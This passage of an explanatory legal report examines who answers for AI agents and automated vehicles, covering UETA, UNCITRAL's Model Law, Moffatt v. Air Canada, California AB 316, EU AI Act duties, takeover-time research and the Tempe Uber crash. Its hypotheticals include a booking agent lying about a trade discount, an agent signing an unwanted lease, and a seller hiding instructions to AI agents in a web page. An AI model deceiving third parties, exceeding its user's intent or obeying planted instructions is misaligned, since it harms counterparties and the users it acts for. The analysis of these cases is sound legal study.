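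Intent is a more technical difficulty, because many offences require knowledge or recklessness, and it is disputed whether software has either. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts infer an agent's state of mind from its instructions, the information it had and its written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Legislators could instead drop the mental element and make the test whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. That seems the better choice for the hotel, which mainly needs to know whether the claim was false and foreseeably cost it money.

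*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts the idea of duties without personhood but doubts that developers can make unlawful conduct technically infeasible. Deep learning doesn't produce a list of rules that an engineer can inspect and correct. The original proposal doesn't need such a list, because it relies on agents' ability to read and reason about ordinary legal texts. But then tests can show only that an agent usually obeys the law, so there is good reason to keep somebody liable when it doesn't.

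Perfect obedience could also cause trouble. Scholars at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 noted that people often resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and asked whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). The German shuttle stuck behind a removal van has a human supervisor who can approve crossing the white line. An AI agent in a similar position would have to decide for itself, or stop and ask.

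### Letting AI-run companies own things

Giving an AI legal personality would go further than giving it duties. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for autonomous AI. According to *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025), opponents replied that AI has no assets and that courts can't jail it or fine it separately from the company that owns it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) counts the "automated driving system entity" among proposals to give AI some legal personality, but in Australia's proposal that entity is a company that certifies the software, so the software doesn't become a legal person.

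A newer proposal tries to supply the missing assets. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and a public register would list its human owners. The government would issue it a digital key, which its agents would use to identify themselves and to spend its money. If the booking agent worked for an A-corp, the hotel could check the key, learn which company it was dealing with and later sue that company without working out which of its many agents had made the false claim. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a longer paper by the same three writers, explains that ordinary companies can already be responsible for an unidentified employee's wrong.

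They also expect the threat of losing assets to influence the AI directly. An agent needs computing power to pursue its goals, so the agent that holds the key should be careful about which other agents it trusts. This idea is more speculative than the register. It might work for an AI that runs a trading business for years, but an agent that runs for four minutes to book a hotel has little reason to protect next month's computing budget.

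The company could also have almost no assets. The legislation proposed on CLS Blue Sky Blog includes the register, compulsory registration in fields such as finance and healthcare, and identity checks, but no minimum capital or compulsory insurance. Customers are expected to check that an A-corp is solvent. A hotel can do that before it accepts a booking, but a stranger whose medical records an agent leaks never chose to deal with the company. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would solve much of this problem.

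Argentina may try something similar. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, and the Senate was debating it by late June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). Such a company would have "Automatizada" in its name and be liable with its own assets for harm its agents caused. The bill had not become law by late September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it would make the country a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

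The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least attach names and assets to them. They concede that the Argentine bill lacks the registers, keys and ownership disclosure that their answer depends on. Another risk is that the rights attached to personhood will expand. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the US Supreme Court affirmed corporations' right to free speech in 2010 and ruled in 2014 that privately held ones also have religious rights. If a legislature made AI-run companies legal persons only so that they would pay their debts, those companies might later claim a right to fund election campaigns.

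The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan thinks personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp has human owners but needs no human officers, and courts don't usually punish shareholders for what a company does. Requiring an A-corp to have one human director would answer part of her objection. Britain may similarly require a self-driving company to nominate an individual who is responsible for its safety information. The director would need real access to what the agents were doing to avoid being in the position of a ship's master whose screen has frozen.

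Legal personhood looks most useful for an agent that nobody owns, perhaps because its owner has died or someone set it up to act for itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to exclude such agents instead. Every obligation would attach to an existing legal person, and an agent without a clear owner couldn't register. If a registered agent lost its owner, its authority would end when its credentials expired, and the systems covered by the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. However, an ownerless agent could still do business with anyone who didn't ask for credentials.

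## The principal answers for what the agent does

Most AI agents act for a person or firm within a court's jurisdiction, so judges seldom need to decide whether the software is a legal person. Under the default rule of commercial law, whatever the software does counts as the act of the person who uses it. For example, a flour order placed by a bakery's agent counts as the bakery's order.

Lawmakers wrote this rule in the 1990s for computers that reordered stock when it ran low. It now covers AI agents that buy and sell, and these agents need no licence or authorisation. The rule works fairly well for contracts, but less well when an agent injures a stranger or does something its user never wanted.

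### Why the principal bears the risk

The bakery chose to hand the job to the agent. It keeps the savings when the agent finds cheap flour, so it seems fair for it to bear the loss when the agent overpays. It can set limits, such as a spending cap, a list of approved mills or a rule that a person must approve anything over £500. The mill can't set these limits. It receives an order with the bakery's name and payment details, and often can't tell whether a person or a program sent it.

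The rule also prevents the bakery from keeping only its good bargains. If it could disown any order that no human had read, it would keep an order when the price of flour rose the next week, but cancel and buy again for less when the price fell. Mills would then either charge agents more or refuse to deal with them. Businesses that use agents therefore benefit from a rule that binds them to their agents' orders, even if one of them occasionally regrets an order.

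### Contracts that no human reads

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute for the states published by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds to messages "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two of these programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. A program can also form a contract with a person, as when a customer orders from an online bookshop.

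Contracts normally require intention, which UETA's drafters said comes from programming and using the machine. The bakery meant to buy flour whenever it ran short, and that is enough, even though nobody there intended to buy it at midnight on that particular Tuesday. The office manager who asked an AI agent for six hotel rooms had a vaguer intention. She wanted a booking but had no particular hotel in mind, and she didn't intend the false claim to a trade discount.

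The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. They also expected that AI might one day produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Such agents now exist, which weakens the drafters' reasoning more than the rule itself, because the bakery still chose to delegate and still profits from it, whether or not the software has anything like a will.

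Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2004), a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable. UETA attributes a message to a person if it was that person's act, and under its official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. Neither statute specifies how far an agent can stray from its instructions before its acts stop being the user's.

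UETA gives people some protection when they deal with other people's machines, but less when they use their own. Suppose a café owner orders coffee through a supplier's bot and types 90 kilos instead of 9. If the bot gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order, provided she tells the supplier promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the beans, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The supplier can't remove this right by contract, but it could satisfy the rule with a simple confirmation screen.

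If the café's own AI agent orders 90 kilos by mistake, this right to cancel doesn't apply. Unless the café and the supplier had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the café has to rely on the general law of mistake. It would then usually need to show something more, such as that the supplier had reason to know of the error.

### Orders that nobody expected

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with such surprises more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, but more than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce, so this one may spread too.

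Businesses can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if that person doesn't know about each step. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade.

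In the hotel example, these factors support different answers. The travel site configured and deployed the agent, but the architecture firm set the budget and got the rooms. The firm is probably the user for this booking. A court might hesitate to treat it as the user if the travel site had told its agent to look for discounts without the firm's knowledge.

Under the Model Law, a user can't deny that an action was its own merely because the result was unexpected. But under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party may not rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

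Suppose the café is in a country that has adopted Article 8, and its agent normally orders 9 kilos of coffee a week.

| What the agent does | Could the café reasonably have expected it? | Should the seller have known that the café didn't? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 12 kilos before a public holiday | Yes | No | The café must pay |
| Orders 90 kilos from a wholesaler that has never dealt with the café | No | Probably not | The café must pay |
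| Orders 90 kilos from its usual supplier | No | Probably | The supplier can't hold the café to the order |
| Buys a costly subscription because the seller hid instructions to AI agents in its web page | No | Yes, because the seller caused it | The seller can't hold the café to the purchase |

The café therefore bears the risk of surprises that an honest seller couldn't have noticed. UNCITRAL starts from this position because the café chose to use the system. It made Article 8 optional partly because existing law on mistake might be enough, and a special rule could interfere with it.

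The rule is harder to apply if the supplier is automated too. Nobody at the supplier read the order for 90 kilos, so it is unclear what the supplier "knew". UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its software and the circumstances in which it deployed the software, but decided to leave the matter to judges. A judge could ask what a competent clerk would have noticed, since otherwise a supplier could avoid Article 8 by replacing its clerks with software.

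The Model Law establishes whose action it was and leaves other law to decide who pays for any harm. Under Article 10, though, using an automated system is not by itself an excuse for breaking a legal rule. Businesses that often deal with each other can settle more of this in advance. Some trading platforms already have rules for reversing erroneous trades. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of May 2026. Terms like these can't help a stranger whom the agent harms, because the stranger never agreed to them.

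### Authority and loyalty

The law of agency is much older than any of these statutes. It applies when one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control, as an estate agent does for a seller. Legislators wrote the electronic-agent rules to avoid fitting software into agency law, but courts may still turn to that law when an AI agent does something more complicated than a simple task such as reordering flour.

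A human agent can bind her principal in two main ways. She has actual authority to do what she reasonably understands her principal to want. If the architecture firm tells a clerk to book rooms for up to £900, the clerk has actual authority to spend that much. She has apparent authority to do more if the firm's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that she may. If she has booked the firm's travel for years and now spends £1,100, the hotel can hold the firm to the booking, because the hotel couldn't have known about the limit.

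Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably understood, and it is debatable whether software understands anything in the relevant sense. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have taken the instruction to mean. For example, no reasonable person would take "stay within the budget" as permission to lie about a discount.

Apparent authority is harder to apply to an AI agent, because it must come from the principal's conduct rather than the agent's own assurances. A human buyer may have a job title, a company email address and a history with the supplier. An AI agent that a firm uses for the first time may have only a card number and a message, which anybody could have written, saying that it acts for the firm.

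Treating the agent as a tool avoids both difficulties, but it can bind the principal in cases where agency law wouldn't. If a human clerk goes beyond both kinds of authority, the firm generally isn't bound unless it later accepts the deal. A tool can't exceed its authority, so everything it does is the firm's act. UNCITRAL's Article 8 restores some of the lost protection by stopping an outsider from relying on a deal that the outsider should have known the firm didn't expect. A country that treats AI agents as tools has good reason to adopt that article.

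Harm to outsiders falls under *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"), the form of vicarious liability that applies to employers. If a human clerk lied to a hotel to save her employer money, the firm would probably be liable. With an AI agent, two steps in the argument for liability become doubtful.

The first is control. The architecture firm chose the goal, but the developer's training and the travel site's configuration shaped how the agent pursued it. The firm's lawyers would argue that this made the agent more like an independent contractor than an employee.

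The employee must also have committed a wrong. Software currently has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't commit a wrong, which is partly why O'Keefe and colleagues want to give it duties. A simpler solution is for the court to ask whether the same conduct would have been wrongful if a human clerk had done it. If so, the firm would be as liable for its AI agent as for a clerk, and would have no legal reason to prefer one over the other.

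Agency law protects the principal too. A human agent must be loyal, take care, keep confidences and pass on relevant facts. A travel agent who secretly takes commission from a hotel breaks her duty to the client she sent there. The client can sue her, and she also risks losing her reputation and income.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that AI agents can't offer this kind of loyalty. An agent takes instructions from its developer, its user and the company that hosts the model, and the developer's can override the user's for safety reasons. That is partly desirable, since an agent completely loyal to its user would also carry out illegal orders. But it means the architecture firm might have to pay for a hotel that the agent chose because the travel site earns more from it.

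The paper would treat the company that provides the agent as the legal agent, fully responsible for what the software does. It also notes that people may be mistaken about whose agent they are using. A customer who asks an airline's own AI agent for a cheap flight is, at most, an outsider dealing with the airline's representative. The travel site's booking agent is somewhere in between, so a court can apply the default rule to it only after someone establishes whether it was working for the firm, the site or both.

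### Air Canada's chatbot

A small claim in Canada shows how readily a tribunal may hold a company to what its software tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the discount the same month, but didn't get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

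In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

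Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another.

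People cite the case often for such a small decision. Steve Hedley, a legal academic, commented within days that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada made the tribunal's job easy because it didn't explain how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms the airline relied on. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and still got one freak answer would have a better defence.

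The chatbot also did no more than give information to the airline's own customer. The decision is good support for holding a travel site to what its agent tells users, but it doesn't settle whether a user has to pay when an agent working for her buys the wrong thing.

### California rules out one excuse

California has banned the argument that Rivers found remarkable. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law, known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to the developer, the travel site and the architecture firm.

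The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, reported no known case of a defendant winning with this argument. Its example of a failed attempt was *Moffatt*, although it attributed Rivers's summary of the airline's position, "separate legal entity", to the airline itself. The bill was therefore a precaution. Supporters wanted to avoid decades of litigation in which technology companies tested theories that blamed their software.

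TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges would exclude any evidence about how the AI behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was at fault.

Defendants could still make much of the banned argument in terms of foreseeability. Although the architecture firm can't tell a Californian court that the agent invented the discount by itself, it can say that no reasonable customer would have expected a booking agent to do so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) accepted that AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, so this defence will sometimes be good.

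The change still matters, because foreseeability depends on what the defendant knew or should have known. If the travel site had already received three complaints about invented discounts, it could hardly call another invented discount unforeseeable, however autonomous its agent was. But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, so the hotel still has to prove negligence or some other ground for its claim.

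### What European deployers must do

The European Union's AI Act places duties on businesses before anything goes wrong. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The architecture firm, like the travel site, could therefore be a deployer, but someone who uses an agent to book a family holiday would not be.

Most of a deployer's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring. If a supermarket chain uses an AI agent to screen job applications, Article 26 requires the chain to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior assistant who isn't allowed to overrule the agent's rankings wouldn't qualify. The chain must also tell staff and applicants that it uses the agent, and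 monitor how the agent works. If the agent appears to present a serious risk, the chain must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. The chain must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, compared with the 30 days that the IMO's Code recommends for ships.

A deployer can also take on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose. With a general-purpose agent, a company can do the last of these without meaning to. For example, a manager who asks an email assistant to rank job applicants may make her employer a provider.

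These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for some others. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act should take full effect in 2028. The amendment did not change the substance of the oversight duties, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). It also didn't delay the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

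The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only gained time (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Because of the delay, the supermarket can spend another year letting an agent reject job applicants without the competent overseer that the Act will eventually require. A firm that makes an ordinary hotel booking through an agent will have no duty under Article 26 even after the delay ends, because such a booking isn't high-risk.

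### Users who can't foresee or inspect

Suppose a florist pays £30 a month for an AI agent that handles her orders and bills. After it has worked well for a year, the developer updates the model overnight, and the next day the agent signs a two-year lease for a cold-storage unit three times the size of her shop. She didn't know about the update and couldn't have examined the model if she had. Under the default rule she is bound by the lease, unless the leasing company should have realised that something was wrong.

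The main objection to the rule is that it puts the risk on the person who understands it least. Employers also answer for conduct they never imagined, but they know from experience what clerks tend to get wrong, and they can ask for references. An AI agent's behavior can also change overnight for every business that uses it, which doesn't happen with clerks. UNCITRAL accepts that users may have little control over a system that somebody else operates, and may not understand technical information about it even if they receive it.

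Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, replies that users needn't all bear the same responsibility. The developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, because it chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and it can spread the cost across its customers through the price. A user's responsibility should rise with her ability to make an informed decision about using the system. It makes little sense to blame only the developer if a doctor knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and still relies solely on its output to treat a patient, but the florist made no comparable choice.

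This is a good way to decide who should bear the final loss, but not whether the lease is valid. The leasing company can't tell whether it is dealing with a florist or a bank, so it couldn't rely on any order if validity depended on the customer's technical knowledge. It would be better to hold the florist to the lease and let her recover the cost from the developer. The Model Law doesn't rule out such claims.

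The florist's contract with the developer may limit what she can recover. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability, require arbitration and rule out class actions. If the cap is one month's fee, she gets £30 towards a two-year lease. Making responsibility depend on knowledge and control would therefore do little for small customers unless legislators or courts also limited those terms.

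The approach could also discourage firms from reading their agents' logs, because a firm would answer only for what it knew. A firm should instead answer for what a business of its size could reasonably have found out, which would require more of a bank than of a florist.

Herbosch thinks developers should warn users so that they are better informed, though he accepts that complex systems are hard to describe in a warning. The florist can't act on a notice that the agent "may make mistakes". If the developer instead warns her that it can sign contracts longer than a year, and puts a switch to turn this off next to the warning, she knows what could happen and how to prevent it. If she then left the switch on, it would be fair for her to bear more of the loss.

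## Can a supervising human intervene in time?

The florist could also tell her agent to ask before it signs anything. If she then approved the two-year lease, it would seem fairer to hold her to it, but only if she had a realistic chance of noticing that the unit was three times the size of her shop. The same condition applies to the ship's master ashore and the user-in-charge. A law that puts a person in command, or on call, relies on that person being able to notice trouble, understand it and act before it does harm.

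Responding to an alarm is easier than spotting a problem without one. Most of the good evidence is about alarms.

### How long drivers take to resume control

In a typical experiment, volunteers sit in a driving simulator. The software drives while they read, play a game or watch the road, and then an alarm sounds because, for example, two crashed cars are blocking the lane. The researchers time how long each volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people each went through 18 scenarios, which differed in visibility, the gap to the car in front and how that car accelerated. They took 3.12 seconds to react on average.

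*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest analysis, combined 129 studies that reported 520 average takeover times. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A slow takeover isn't always a bad one, because drivers with more time tend to use it, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust the seat.

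Takeover time depended heavily on what the driver was doing beforehand. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. In a few studies, drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert ones. These results support the British approach of letting the user-in-charge use the car's built-in screen but not her phone.

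Drivers were also one second faster on their second takeover, and most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions. The published averages therefore probably understate how long a commuter would need if she hasn't had to take over in months.

A driver who takes over quickly can still drive badly. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that the 129-study analysis measured takeover time but not quality, and that individuals could have been much slower than the averages. They noted that collisions happen among the outliers. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews research in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner but didn't reliably drive better afterwards. Mental load was a better predictor of how well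 they drove. A driver who has just been struggling with a difficult work problem might therefore take the wheel promptly and still brake too hard.

### Are ten seconds enough?

UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a transition demand. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the most recent review, covers 100 articles and broadly supports a period of about that length. Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds, which several studies found too short. Recommended periods range from 5 to 15 seconds, and one study seeking a safe but efficient takeover found 10 acceptable.

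Liang and colleagues divide the takeover period into the time the driver needs to start controlling the car and a buffer to deal with the situation. In the studies that allowed the comparison, drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average to start controlling the car, and the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds. The total is just under 9 seconds, so 10 seconds should be enough for a typical driver.

The law also has to deal with unusually slow drivers, because takeover times have a long tail. Suppose, for illustration, that one driver in a hundred needs more than 10 seconds. A fleet that issued 50,000 transition demands a month would then have 500 late responses, and each late driver would lose her immunity when the transition period ended.

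A longer notice period isn't always safer, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The best length also depends on the measure. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver needs and adjust the period. This is sensible engineering, but it would complicate the law. Responsibility would pass to two drivers at different moments if the car estimated from camera images that one was more tired, and a court would need the record of that estimate.

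Overall, the experiments support 10 seconds as a minimum for a driver who is awake, in an ordinary situation, in a car that can stop safely if she doesn't respond. They don't show that everyone who misses the deadline has been careless. Most of them were also run in simulators, and Liang and colleagues found that response times in real cars can differ substantially.

None of this helps much if the alarm comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Even the shortest average takeover time in the 129 studies was longer than that.

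### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was in the driving seat of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9.58 pm, on a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Herzberg died at the scene.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

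| Time before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and doesn't predict that she will cross | Is looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Is looking down |
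| About 1 second | Is still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages when she steers | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Whenever the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system wouldn't brake hard just to lessen the impact. The designers were relying on Vasquez to do that, but the system didn't alert her until it was too late.

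The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had been looking down at the console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. A television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, since nothing blocked the view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds.

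Uber had made it harder for operators to stay attentive. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. Over 11 months, managers caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and had received a performance reward at the end of 2017.

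The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop checking a system that usually works, as contributing factors. It said Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing also contributed. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

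Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and gave no further reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car alone, and said the crash was "not a question of if but when", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

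### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take most of the moral and legal blame even if she had little control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary on EPIC's website. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the argument from several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them.

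In Tempe, the criminal law treated the two sides much as Elish would predict. Vasquez got a criminal conviction. Uber didn't face a charge, although it had removed the second operator, left the Volvo's braking switched off and designed a system that gave its last line of defence a fifth of a second's warning. (It did lose its permission to test in Arizona.)

But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. She could have braked at any point, and her training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. If she had been watching the road and a parked lorry had hidden Herzberg until the last second, convicting her would have been a much clearer case of blaming the nearest human.

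It is fairer to call the blame incomplete. Vasquez could have prevented this crash, but Uber could also have prevented the conditions that made such a crash likely. Each operator may honestly believe that she won't look away, but a company with 254 operators in Tempe, some of whom it had already caught using phones, should have known that some would. The law has good reason to hold a company responsible for designing a job that people predictably do badly, as well as the individual who does it badly.

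### How many vehicles one person can supervise

A remote supervisor is farther from the vehicle and usually has more vehicles to supervise. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The number of cars in use per agent was somewhat lower because some would have been charging or under repair. China's regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

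There is even less guidance on how many drones or ships one person can supervise, since American pilots normally command one small drone at a time and the IMO hasn't set a number for ships.

These ratios mean little unless we also know how often the vehicles need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that the office asked seven companies for this figure in 2026 and all seven refused to give it. An anonymous former Waymo operator said in 2021 that he had to step in about 30 times a day, but that is one person's account of much older technology.

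Waymo's own figures put an upper limit on how much help its agents could give. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week, so its agents could spend at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on each ride on average, including time spent dealing with collisions and the police. The cars must therefore have handled most of the driving without help, but agents could still have answered several short requests on every ride.

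Remote help also takes time to arrive. Waymo told the senator's office that the one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for its American agents and 250 for those overseas. A car at 30 mph travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, and much further while a person looks at the picture and decides. Remote assistance therefore suits situations where the car can wait, such as a blocked lane, but is too slow to help when a child runs into the road.

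But waiting doesn't guarantee good advice. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions. Yet the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

### Working out the load

A simple formula estimates how busy a supervisor will be:

share of her time = number of units × requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

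The numbers in these two examples are hypothetical. If one person supervises 20 vehicles and each makes one two-minute request an hour, the requests take up 40 minutes of every hour, or 67% of her time. If a firm runs 50 AI agents, each needing six half-minute approvals an hour, the approvals take 150 minutes of work every hour, so the firm needs at least three people even if no one takes a break.

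If requests arrive at random, a supervisor who is busy 67% of the time will already be helping another vehicle when about two in three of them come in. Standard queueing formulas put the average wait at 2 minutes if every request takes exactly two minutes, and at 4 minutes if some are very short and others very long. With three people handling the 50 agents, and request lengths varying in the same way, the average wait is about 40 seconds. A fourth person would cut it to about 6 seconds, although the team would look overstaffed on average.

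Assuming that requests arrive at random is still fairly optimistic, because one event can affect many vehicles. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 15 of the 20 vehicles need help at once, the last one waits 28 minutes. A regulator who approves a remote operations centre should therefore ask how it performs in its worst ten minutes rather than in an average hour.

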